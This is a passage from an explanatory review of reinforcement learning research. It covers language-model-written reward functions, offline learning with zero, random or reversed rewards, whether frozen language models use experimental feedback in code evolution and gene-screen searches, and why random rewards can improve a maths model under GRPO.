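plus a bonus if it has completed the task. The number γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A known theorem guarantees that the progress terms don't change which behavior is best, so a poor estimate of progress can slow learning but can't replace the goal with a different one. On two hard tasks this method succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while earlier systems, including Text2Reward with its human feedback, stayed below 15%. The robots also received a description of their current subtask, so the better reward function doesn't deserve all the credit. Still, a better way of asking for the reward function did more on these tasks than human feedback on a worse one.

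Harder tasks seem to need repeated feedback and revision, though automatic feedback can be enough. In Eureka, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write 16 reward functions per round and used an automatic score to select the best for revision. After five rounds, with five restarts per task, Eureka beat the experts' reward functions on 83% of 29 tasks. Two rounds also did better than 32 first attempts on both sets of tasks. Ma and colleagues didn't repeat that comparison with the full 80 attempts per run, so it is a less complete control than OpenLoop.

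*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) reports the most dramatic comparison. In its system, LIMEN, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes both the reward function and the code that determines what the robot or player observes. LIMEN makes 30 attempts, each building on earlier ones and guided by an automatically measured success rate. On a grid task of placing one object next to another, this loop reached 97% success, while 30 independent samples averaged 2.1%. On a harder task with several rooms and steps, the figures were 76% and 0.8%.

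This comparison is between the average independent sample and the loop's best result. Jaswal and colleagues plot the best of the 30 samples without giving its score, but it can't be above 63%, because thirty success rates that average 2.1% add up to 63 percentage points. On the harder task, the limit is 24%. The loop's best result is well above the limit on both tasks.

But the 76% comes from the best of five searches on the harder task. Another search reached 69%, and the other three stalled below 10%. A typical search on this task might have done no better than picking the best of 30 independent samples. On the easier task, all five searches reached at least 87%, so that result is much more reliable.

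Much of LIMEN's gain on the grid tasks also has little to do with rewards. When the loop could change only the reward function, success was 19% on the object-placing task and 1% on the harder one. When it could change only the observations, success on the object-placing task reached 99%. The player had lacked information about the objects' relative positions, which no reward function could supply. The reverse was true for a robot arm following a moving target, where changing only the observations gave 0% success and changing only the reward gave 70%.

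*Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) lets a language-model agent run the search itself. The systems described so far follow a fixed rule about which earlier attempts go into the prompt. Here the agent keeps every reward function, score, training curve and error message in files with its own notes, and decides what to read before writing the next batch. All of the feedback is automatic. On ten two-handed manipulation tasks, with 128 reward functions per task, the agent's best functions averaged 91.8% success, compared with 79.2% for the best of five scripted systems. The agent and Eureka had the same number of training runs, but the agent used far more language-model computation, reading about 177,000 tokens per reward function compared with Eureka's roughly 4,000.

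The record of past results mattered more for some tasks than for others. Li and colleagues tested seven reduced versions of the system, most of which restricted the agent's access to past results or changed how it alternated between refining and starting over. On average, these versions lost 6% of the gain on traffic-signal control but 58% on running a power grid. In the traffic task, signal controllers receive delay information at every step, and all the search methods reached nearly the same performance. On the power grid, a controller learns whether it did well only at a blackout or after four simulated weeks, and most of the scripted systems never completed a scenario.

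The language model's ability also mattered. A model without step-by-step reasoning gained almost nothing from the same loop, records and budget. So a capable model and detailed feedback each made the other more useful on the difficult tasks. The easy tasks left little room for either to improve results.

### When no score captures the goal

None of the automatic systems can work without a score, and for some goals nobody knows how to write one. One solution is to describe the goal in words. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), Kwon and colleagues gave a language model a description of what a user wanted, or a few examples. The model then read a record of each attempt and judged whether it met the user's objective, and they used that judgment as the reward. This method uses human input but not human feedback, since the user never judges an attempt, and it works only to the extent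 that people can say in advance what they want.

People often find it easier to react to an attempt than to say in advance what they want. Ma and colleagues replaced Eureka's automatic feedback with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. They showed 20 people videos of the resulting robot and of one trained with Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human comments, even though it ran a bit slower and so had a lower automatic score. The comments had asked for a safer and more stable gait, which the score didn't measure because it was based on speed.

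Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, made the most direct comparison between human and automatic feedback. Their system keeps a population of reward functions and has GPT-4 modify or combine the better ones. They ran both REvolve and Eureka twice, once with human preferences and comments and once with an automatic score and training statistics. To reduce the risk of recall, they renamed the variables in the environment and didn't tell GPT-4 which simulator it was. A new group of people then compared videos of the final robots, which gave these Elo ratings:

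| Task | Eureka, automatic | Eureka, human | REvolve, automatic | REvolve, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1411 | 1499 | 1529 | 1575 |
| Humanoid running | 1434 | 1557 | 1514 | 1586 |
| Hand opening a door | 1443 | 1522 | 1524 | 1594 |

Human feedback beat automatic feedback in all six comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, its leads of 46 to 123 points mean that people would prefer the version with human feedback about 57% to 67% of the time, a moderate advantage. Ten people each judged 20 pairs of videos per generation for seven generations. That is about 1,400 judgments, nearly thirty times as many as in ICPL. Hazra and colleagues used only two random seeds because of the compute required. They had no open-loop control, so the results don't show how either kind of feedback compares with GPT-4's unaided attempts.

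More surprisingly, the versions with human feedback also did better on the automatic score, which the other versions were designed to raise directly. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the automatic feedback contained too little information on two of the tasks, where it covered little more than the humanoid's speed or the number of steps the hand needed. The driving score also included collisions and distance, and human feedback gave REvolve its smallest lead on that task. If this explanation is right, a more detailed automatic score would remove part of the advantage of human feedback. People would still have to supply the rest, which would be a matter of taste.

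The jump experiment by Yu and colleagues is the clearest example of what human preferences add. They asked for a humanoid that would "jump like a real human", and the most common result was what they call a leg-lift jump, in which the robot raises one leg, pushes off with the other and lowers the raised leg to stay in the air longer. A score based on height off the ground would have rewarded this. In the first round, the volunteer chose a robot whose movement looked like an attempt to jump with both legs, even though it never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before taking off.

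The open-loop control drew on 36 reward functions in each of five experiments. Twenty people compared its best video with one from ICPL, and 17 preferred ICPL. If people had no preference, at least 17 of 20 would choose ICPL about once in 780 tries. But all 20 judged the same pair of videos, so the vote is strong evidence that ICPL's robot jumped more like a person than the control's did, and much weaker evidence about how often ICPL would produce such a robot.

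Even here, much of the reward design came from the pretrained prior. In a successful run that Yu and colleagues published, GPT-4's first reward function already had terms for upward movement, sideways drift, contact force and leg position. Later rounds mostly adjusted how sensitive the reward was to each. The volunteer contributed by recognizing a promising failure that an obvious score would have rejected. This was possible only because GPT-4 had produced such a failure, and Yu and colleagues list the method's dependence on the variety of the first attempts as one of its limitations.

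## When can a robot learn from recorded data without any reward?

In the reward-design experiments, the prior came from the text and code a language model was trained on. A robot can also start from recordings of earlier behavior. Offline reinforcement learning trains a robot entirely on such recordings, which list the robot's state at each moment, its action, the reward it earned and the state that followed. The robot runs no new trials during training, which is useful when trials are slow, expensive or dangerous.

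Recordings cover only a small part of what a robot could do. An algorithm may greatly overestimate the value of an action that appears nowhere in the data, and without new trials it cannot correct the mistake. Offline algorithms therefore keep the robot close to the recorded behavior, which makes the recordings a strong prior. If the recordings come from a skilled robot, copying them produces skilled behavior regardless of the reward.

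### Blank rewards

Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, tested how much the reward matters. They took D4RL, a standard collection of recorded datasets, and replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average reward. Then they reran four standard algorithms. Their longer paper, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), gives these scores for one of the four, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), averaged over three runs:

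| Task and source of recordings | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cheetah, partly trained robot | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 |
| Running cheetah, expert robot | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 |
| One-legged hopper, expert robot | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 | 18.3 |
| Small maze, trips to random goals | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Larger maze, trips to random goals | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
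| Merging traffic, random control | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |

With recordings of a partly trained cheetah, replacing the true reward with zero lowered the score by less than 5%. With the expert cheetah, using either zero or the average reward worked slightly better than using the true one. With the expert hopper, the average reward also worked slightly better, but zero lowered the score by about a quarter. In the mazes, the score fell to roughly the level of random actions. The maze recordings show a lot about how to move around, but the ball in them heads for one random goal after another, so only the reward identifies the goal that counts.

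Shin and colleagues conclude that expert recordings often give expert performance without a useful reward, but their own scores are weak evidence for this. Even with the true reward, AWR scored only 468 when it learned from the expert cheetah's recordings, about a ninth of its score with the partly trained cheetah's. The reward made little difference with the expert recordings, but the resulting robot did not reach expert performance.

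### Why AWR turns into imitation

AWR first estimates V(s), the average total reward that followed state s in the recordings. It then trains the robot to imitate the recorded actions, giving each one the weight

exp((R − V(s))/β)

R is the total reward that followed this particular action, and β controls how much the outcome affects the weight. With β = 1, an action that led to one point more than average gets a weight of 2.7 and one that led to one point less gets 0.37, so AWR imitates actions more strongly when they turned out well.

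If every reward is zero, R and V(s) are both zero, so every action has a weight of exp(0) = 1. The robot then copies good and bad recorded actions alike, which is called behavior cloning. Similarly, in the RLHF formula, a reward that doesn't depend on the answer leaves the base model unchanged.

A constant nonzero reward can still carry information. If all recordings from a given state run for the same time, they collect the same total and the weights stay at 1. But a hopper recording stops when the robot falls. With a positive reward at every step, longer recordings collect more, so AWR favors the actions that kept the robot upright. Consistent with this explanation, AWR scored higher with the average reward than with zero reward on all five hopper datasets. Cheetah recordings all run for 1,000 steps, and the two rewards gave scores within 4% of each other on four of the five cheetah datasets.

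### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Some algorithms do much better than the recorded behavior even when trained with the wrong reward, so imitation doesn't explain everything. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, a random number at each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. They trained about 16,000 policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions) with five algorithms. The table shows ten-run averages for one algorithm, ATAC, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100.

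| Recordings | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Cheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Hopper, mixed training history | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Cheetah, partly trained and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The true hopper reward favors staying up and moving forward, so the reversed reward penalizes both. Yet in the first row, the robot trained on the reversed reward scored 91.5, well above imitation and slightly above training on the true reward. The recorded hoppers stayed up for an average of 457 steps, while the policies trained on wrong rewards stayed up for at least 997 out of a possible 1,000.

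Li and colleagues trace this to two causes. One is pessimism, which means the algorithm assigns very low values to anything the recordings don't cover. The other is a bias in the recordings, which they illustrate with a small grid containing a key and some lava. Recordings stopped early if the robot touched the lava, but a robot that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic algorithm assigns very low values to whatever would have followed an early stop, so the best plan it can find is one that stays within the recorded data indefinitely. That plan avoids the lava and ends at the key, even if the reward penalizes reaching it. Plain imitation fails on this grid because it copies one action at a time without regard to where the sequence leads.

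*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes the reward it gets, subject to staying within the recorded data over the long term. The paper calls this tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct", though the robot needs no goal of surviving. The reward only affects which of the policies that stay within the data the algorithm picks, so if all of them are good, a wrong reward does no harm. With the hopper, the longest recordings are mostly of a robot moving forward well, so a policy that stays within the data also hops forward.

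This stops working in the last two rows. The mixed hopper data comes from many policies of varying quality, so a robot can perform either well or badly while staying close to it. The cheetah never falls, so a recording's length doesn't indicate its quality, and the mixed cheetah data contains complete runs that score anywhere from 0 to nearly 100. On both datasets, training with the wrong rewards gave much worse results than training with the true one, and on the mixed cheetah data it also did worse than imitation. Narrow, good data substitutes for feedback, but broad data complements it, because more varied recordings raise the best score a robot can reach with a good reward and also make a bad reward more damaging.

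Two choices in the experiments weaken the result a little. Li and colleagues used true scores to choose the degree of pessimism for each dataset and reward, from up to four settings. A developer without any reward couldn't have done this, so it is another case of feedback hidden in a baseline. They also deleted the moments of falling from the hopper data before training on wrong rewards. Otherwise falling would have counted as recorded behavior, and the algorithm would have had no reason to avoid it. A person therefore still had to decide that falling was bad, although that judgment entered through the data instead of the reward.

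The effect also depends on the algorithm. CQL, a popular alternative, scored 101.2 on the expert hopper data with the true reward and 0.7 with a reward of zero, while plain imitation scored 110.6.

A strong prior can also be a problem. Li and colleagues warn that if the recordings are biased towards behavior that nobody wants, even the right reward won't produce the right behavior. They give gender and racial bias in data as examples that a developer can't easily fix by relabeling the rewards.

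### A robot that explores before anyone judges it

A robot that learns online, by making new attempts, has no recordings to fall back on. At first it moves at random, and a person who compares two clips of random twitching learns little about which is better, and neither does the reward model. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, dealt with this by adding a pretraining phase without any task reward. (PEBBLE is the method that served as a baseline for ICPL.) For the first 10,000 steps, the robot earns

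log(distance from its current state to the k-th nearest state it has visited)

States unlike any earlier ones therefore earn the most, and the robot learns to move in varied ways. Only then do the comparisons begin.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE's parts on a four-legged walking robot, using 1,400 comparisons that a computer generated from the true score. Relabeling, or recalculating the reward for all past experience whenever the reward model changes, helped most. Adding the pretraining phase made learning faster still and raised the final score. Adding the same phase to their version of the older method by Christiano and colleagues improved results on two of three tasks.

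This prior contains nothing about walking, so it can't replace the comparisons. Lee and colleagues say it makes the comparisons more informative, which is plausible. But a robot that has practiced moving may also learn to walk sooner from the same comparisons, and their test doesn't separate the two effects. A test could separate them by pretraining the robot but taking the first clips from an untrained one.

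### A prior written by hand

A developer can also write down a rough guess at the reward and let people correct it. In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), the reward is the sum

r(s,a) = r⁰(s,a) + r′(s,a)

where r⁰ is the guess, which stays fixed, and r′ is a correction that a neural network learns from preference comparisons. For a robot arm, r⁰ might simply be higher when the hand is closer to the object.

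In door-unlocking and button-pressing tests, robots trained on the guess alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding comparisons raised this to 100%. With a guess of zero, the method at first did worse than PEBBLE. Cao and colleagues attribute this to having removed PEBBLE's pretraining phase, which is some further evidence that the phase is useful.

They also reversed the sign of the guess. A robot trained on the reversed guess alone failed to learn, but one also trained on comparisons still reached 100%. The correction network receives the value of r⁰ as an input, so it can learn from the comparisons that low values go with preferred behavior. A measurement relevant to the task was therefore useful even when it had the wrong sign.

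A good guess also reduces the number of comparisons needed. The usual number was 50 every 5,000 steps, or 5,000 in total. With only five every 5,000 steps, PEBBLE's success rate dropped below 60%, while the versions with a guess written by a person or a language model stayed at 85% or above. Here the prior replaced about nine tenths of the labels. The guess also helped when some labels were wrong. With 10% wrong, a standard preference method succeeded 16% of the time on the button task, compared with 98.8% for the version with the handwritten guess. With 15% wrong, the rates fell to 2.3% and 46%.

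Most of these labels came from a computer, but in one trial five volunteers made 400 comparisons in total to teach a robot to open a window. The handwritten guess at the reward covered only moving the hand towards the object. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE. However, the screen also displayed each clip's total reward as a "soft reference", so the volunteers weren't judging from the clips alone. Because both methods used human feedback, the trial shows that the handwritten guess helped, but not how much the 400 comparisons added to it.

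### Which tasks can test preference learning?

High scores can be very misleading when the prior is this strong. Shin and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of recorded clips and then ran AWR with the learned rewards. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the true reward scores 100, their main version reached 103 with the partly trained cheetah and 93.5 in the small maze. A reward of zero already scores about 95 on the cheetah but only 10 in the maze, so the comparisons added about 8 points on the cheetah and more than 80 in the maze. The maze result took at most 15 comparisons, made by a computer that knew the true reward.

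A preference-learning method can therefore be tested only on tasks where a blank reward fails. Shin and colleagues examined 17 D4RL tasks and kept five by this standard. On one of the five, a kitchen task, the score rounded to 0.3 with either the true reward or a reward of zero. Li and colleagues recommend evaluating every offline algorithm with wrong rewards as well as the true one.

Researchers need a constant positive reward and random actions as baselines, in addition to a reward of zero. On hopper tasks, a reward model could score well just by giving every step the same positive value. In the traffic task, a method could gain 30 points over a zero reward and still do no better than random control. The baselines also have to use the same algorithm as the method under test, since ATAC succeeds with zero rewards on data where CQL fails.

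The clearest tests use target behavior that appears in none of the recordings. Shin and colleagues used recordings of a ball moving between random points in an open maze, none of which included a full circuit. Six participants then compared clips to teach the robot to circle the maze counterclockwise, and all six succeeded. The recordings supplied the individual movements, and the participants' choices determined how the robot combined them. The same participants taught a goal location in the larger maze, where the best version of the method scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for AWR with the true reward and 34.5 for AWR with no reward.

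## Do language models use the results they are shown, or just try again?

In the maze experiments, a training algorithm used people's comparisons to change the robot's weights, and so its behavior. A frozen language model's weights stay fixed, so it can only read its results in its prompt. It proposes a program or an experiment, is shown the outcome, and proposes again. These outcomes come from automatic evaluators and laboratory data, not from people. They are relevant to human feedback only because both raise the question of whether a model uses the feedback it is given.

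### Simple search against elaborate pipelines

Code-evolution pipelines such as ShinkaEvolve show a language model some of its better programs and ask for improvements. Besides independent sampling, Gideoni and colleagues tested a baseline that generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, and asks for another batch. It uses scores only to pick the final winner.

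The table gives the number of problems on which each baseline matched or beat a purpose-built pipeline.

| Domain | Budget per problem | Pipeline | Independent sampling | Sequential baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Optimization heuristics | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

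In a fourth domain, designing procedures for competition maths questions, ShinkaEvolve's design had a 49% chance of beating the one found by independent sampling, so the two were about equal.

The sequential baseline did well without favoring high-scoring programs, so a model can apparently benefit from seeing its earlier work even if nobody selects the best of it. The benefit was large in the machine learning competitions, where AIDE usually beat independent sampling, but absent in the optimization tasks, where independent sampling did just as well.

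Some of the ties are uninformative because every method may have reached the same limit. On one mathematical problem, the uncertainty inequality, all the methods improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of solutions, all the methods they reran reached 0.3482. This change, made by people, improved the bound by roughly twenty times as much as the search had.

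Other problems had plenty of room for improvement. One is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in eleven dimensions. Both baselines found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402, but AlphaEvolve, a closed system, had reached 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, so its lead isn't evidence that its feedback loop was better.

Comparisons like these are rare. Yang and Shi audited 27 systems that revise their own code or settings for recommending and ranking items. They report that none had been compared, on an equal budget, with random search or with repeated attempts from the same starting point.

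### A task where fresh attempts stall

Independent sampling does much worse on some tasks, as it did against LIMEN's reward-writing loop. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) studied programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among several services. Some services have guaranteed speeds, and when their signals fade, the program must decide which guarantees to drop. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs and a simulator scored them.

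Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Prompting alone sampled 64 programs independently and kept the best. Evolution sampled 16, then revised the best programs over 12 rounds of four proposals. Each revision prompt contained an earlier program's code, its score, and statistics such as how often each service met its target.

Prompting alone improved little after the first few samples, while evolution kept improving. On new simulated conditions, the winning programs averaged 0.158 with prompting alone and 0.327 with evolution. Results varied a lot between runs, and the gap is only about two standard errors, so this is moderate evidence that the evolutionary loop helps. A handwritten rule scored 0.613, well above both methods.

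In a simpler version with two services, the right policy is to stop supporting the guaranteed service once its signal becomes too weak. When the prompt described the environment confidently, 13 of 20 initial programs included such a rule, compared with 3 of 20 under more hedged wording. But no wording led to the right threshold. None of 144 programs written without feedback beat a fixed division of capacity, while evolution using feedback found one that did. The model's prior was enough to suggest the kind of rule, but the right threshold depended on the particular network.

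Evolution that started from an existing program did better than evolution from scratch, even when that program was bad. A crude program with fixed thresholds scored about −0.02 on the new conditions, but evolution that started from it reached 0.529. The crude program contained the formula relating signal quality to speed, which the prompt had left out. This extra information may account for part of the improvement, and it made the later feedback more productive.

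Feedback still left some obvious errors uncorrected. One evolved program overestimated the best possible speed by a factor of five. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari found the faulty number by reading the code. Changing it from 11.8 to 2.19 raised the program's worst-case score from 0.32 to 0.73. A low score doesn't show which line is faulty, and neither does a volunteer's choice between videos.

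### Building on the best attempt

The evolution loop in the network study differs from prompting alone in that the model sees results and builds on earlier programs. Yang and Shi separated these two factors in 1,750 runs on nine tasks, most of which involved improving a prompt or a short program. In every round, the model rewrote either the original version or the best version so far. They also varied how much the model saw of that version's mistakes.

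These are average accuracies for GPT-4.1 mini on the five tasks where the starting version left out important rules:

| Version the model rewrites | Feedback | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 34% |
| Original | Four mistakes, with the right answers | 51% |
| Original | Summary of all mistakes, with examples of right answers | 72% |
| Best so far | Four mistakes, with the right answers | 94% |
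| Best so far | Summary of all mistakes, with examples of right answers | 92% |

Building on the best version mattered more than seeing a fuller account of the mistakes. Yang and Shi tried a stronger model, GPT-4.1, on three tasks, and its revisions were no better.

Inheritance preserves what earlier feedback taught, and it also gives the model more feedback. A model that rewrites the original every time keeps being shown the same four mistakes, but when it builds on the best version, new mistakes replace the ones it has fixed. Over a whole run, it was shown mistakes on about half to nearly nine tenths of the examples, compared with a quarter or less when it started over. Yang and Shi didn't test inheritance without feedback, so their results don't show what inheritance would do by itself, or that feedback matters less.

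Feedback can also make a model worse by distracting it from things it already knew. On a task to write a program that converts durations such as "1h 30m" into seconds, the programs scored 63% without feedback. After the model saw four mistakes, all involving similar formats, accuracy fell to 56% because it wrote code for those formats and dropped others it had handled unprompted. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the same problem, and its accuracy fell from 95% to 86%. Building on the best version of the program solved the problem for both models, because later rounds of feedback covered the neglected formats.

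Without feedback, GPT-4.1 mini did so well on date formats and a logical inference test that neither inheritance nor a fuller list of mistakes made much difference.

### Shuffled outcomes in gene experiments

The sharpest dispute is about language models that choose which genes to alter in search of "hits", or changes with the desired effect. *BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known such system. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system did 21% better on average than Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. But Claude could have done this using only what it had read about biology, without learning from the results.

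Gupta and colleagues tested that possibility by shuffling the outcomes shown to this system, over five rounds of 128 genes chosen from more than 18,000. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a different dataset, which records how switching off each of about 8,000 genes changes the appearance of cells. It used ten rounds of 100 genes and added a version with no outcomes shown. *Biology-in-the-loop* hid the outcomes instead of shuffling them, on 20 screens of roughly 20,000 genes each, again with ten rounds of 100.

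The first five rows of the table are average numbers of hits. The last two are multiples of the number expected by chance.

| Model | Random choice | Outcomes hidden | Outcomes shuffled | Real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.3 | – | 39.1 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 30.3 | – | 30.0 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.3 | – | 54.1 | 53.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0 | 20.1 | – | 21.8 |
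| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.4 | 29.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.0 | 3.65 | – | 4.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0 | 4.38 | – | 4.71 |

Of the three models tested by Gupta and colleagues, the two small ones are a weak test of whether models use results, since Llama barely beat random choice and Qwen didn't beat it at all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a more convincing test because it found far more hits than random choice, so it clearly had some relevant biological knowledge. It performed no worse when shown false outcomes.

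The real outcomes did contain useful information. Gupta and colleagues gave them to a simple statistical method, along with Qwen's internal representations of the genes. That method averaged 54 hits, about twice as many as Qwen found by reading the outcomes in its prompt.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, found 8.9 more hits with real outcomes than with no outcomes, and 10.9 more than with shuffled ones. It found two fewer hits with shuffled outcomes than with none, which suggests that false outcomes misled it, although a difference that small could be chance. On one target it found 43 hits with real outcomes, 17 with none and 12.5 with shuffled ones.

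The model's use of the outcomes shows why pretrained knowledge and feedback can be complements. When one part of a protein complex was a hit, the model then tested the remaining parts. The experiment identified one useful gene, but the model had to know from pretraining which others belonged to the same complex. Without knowledge of biology, it could have done little with the result. However, Wainrib and colleagues made this easier by adding a list of the most common name prefixes among the hits, since related genes often have similar names.

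The newer models in *Biology-in-the-loop* gained much less from seeing real outcomes. With the outcomes hidden, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about nine tenths of their advantage over random choice, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept about half in the study by Wainrib and colleagues.

A system trained specifically for the task got more out of the same kind of feedback. *Biology-in-the-loop* introduces AssayFormer, a small network that learned from 1,349 earlier screens how outcomes should change the next choice. It did poorly without outcomes but reached 4.83 times chance with them. Gemini was still better at starting the search. When it chose the genes for the first three rounds and AssayFormer chose them for the other seven, the score rose to 5.67 times chance, higher than either achieved alone.

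### A strong model that gains little from repeated feedback

*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* complicates the idea that newer models are simply better at using feedback. It used Claude Opus 5 to revise a system that predicts how well altered proteins will work. The experiment replayed 36 existing datasets, starting with 96 measurements and adding 96 in each of six rounds. Opus could change how the predictor was trained and which proteins were measured next.

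Opus scored 0.008 lower than random changes on the main outcome, a transformed correlation between predicted and true rankings. The 95% interval, from −0.034 to 0.018, rules out a large advantage for Opus on this measure.

Random changes are a stronger baseline than they sound, because the procedure kept a change to the predictor only if it improved predictions on held-out portions of the measurements already collected. The random version therefore also benefited from feedback, so the comparison tests whether Opus proposed better changes than random ones, not whether feedback was useful.

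Opus did better on a secondary outcome, the share of the best proteins that the predictor placed near the top. This share was 39.1% with Opus and 35.9% with random changes. But a single recommendation from Opus, made in the first round and never revised, achieved 39.0%, so almost all of the benefit seems to have come from the initial recommendation.

Giving the model less freedom also helped. When new proteins were chosen at random and Opus could change only the predictor, its ranking score was 0.647, compared with 0.590 when it also chose the proteins. The protein study didn't test a one-time recommendation under this restriction, so repeated feedback might still have contributed to the result.

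### What could reconcile the results?

Model strength explains part of the disagreement. Wainrib and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 on the same task with the same prompts, and only Sonnet 4.6 gained significantly from feedback. This was partly because Sonnet 4.5 often proposed genes that weren't in the available library, even though the prompt listed every gene it could choose. With feedback, 45% of its proposals had this problem, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6. The system replaced unavailable genes with random picks, so Sonnet 4.5 may have drawn sensible conclusions from the outcomes but failed to act on them. The two models probably differ in other abilities too, so better list-following may not explain the whole difference.

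A model's strength isn't enough for it to benefit from feedback, however. Opus 5 is more recent than Sonnet 4.6, but repeated feedback didn't detectably help it. A gene experiment returns a hundred outcomes per round, each of which can point to related genes, whereas Opus received a summary of how well the whole predictor was working. It is much harder to tell from such a summary what to do next. Replacing the detailed summary with a single score made almost no difference.

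A model's familiarity with a subject can make feedback more or less useful. Feedback is redundant if the model already knows the answer, as with date formats, and essential if the missing information is arbitrary, as with the names of support queues. Gene experiments fall in between, because the model doesn't know which genes will be hits but knows many of the relationships between genes. Some apparent familiarity may also be memory of the test itself. Wainrib and colleagues warn that their models may have read analyses of the same dataset, which would raise their no-feedback scores and make feedback look less useful.

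More rounds give a model more chances to use feedback. Sonnet 4.6's lead over the version without outcomes widened over its ten rounds, while Gupta and colleagues stopped after five. They also tested under 4% of the available genes, compared with about 12% in the later study, which left fewer chances to follow up a hit. But the models in *Biology-in-the-loop* also had ten rounds and gained much less than Sonnet 4.6, so the number of rounds can't be the main explanation.

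How much room the first proposal left for improvement fits that contrast better. Without any outcomes, Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than four times as many hits as chance, while Sonnet 4.6 found less than twice as many on its own task. Feedback then raised Gemini's result by 8% and Sonnet's by 44%. We would expect this pattern if a strong prior substitutes for feedback, though the two studies also used different models, genes and prompts. Room for improvement isn't enough by itself, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet also found less than twice as many hits as chance but gained nothing from real outcomes. The protein study showed no gain either, although a later check found settings that would have improved the default predictor's ranking score by 0.072.

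A more direct test would run a newer model on the five datasets used by Gupta and colleagues, with real, shuffled and hidden outcomes. Wainrib and colleagues changed both the dataset and the models, so their results don't show whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have learned from their cell images or whether Sonnet 4.6 would have learned from the earlier gene data.

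## Why can a model improve when its rewards are random?

The language models in the last section could ignore the results in their prompts because their weights never changed. In reinforcement learning, the rewards determine how the weights change. It is therefore surprising that a model can improve when its rewards are random, rather than getting worse or, at best, staying the same.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that random rewards can improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained it with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which it had scored 49.4% before training.

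| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers still gives the model some information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward favored mostly sound reasoning. Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about the answer, yet they produced a gain almost three quarters as large as correct rewards did.

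The same random rewards had little effect on most Llama and OLMo2 models, or made them worse. They also had little effect on Qwen's score on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were written after Qwen's training data ended. Correct rewards worked clearly better on that test, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

### How a coin toss moves the weights

These experiments used a popular algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ. GRPO turns the rewards into "advantages":

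Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group's mean reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

It then makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Four answers with rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 get advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change.

When a coin flip decides each reward, four answers are as likely to receive 1, 0, 1, 0 as 0, 1, 0, 1. Those two outcomes push the weights in opposite directions, so the average push is zero. But each training step applies only one outcome, so the weights still change. The model writes its next answers with the changed weights, gets another random push, and gradually drifts from where it started. Under the RLHF formula, the best model for an uninformative reward is the starting model, so any improvement must come from this drift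 or from a bias in the algorithm.

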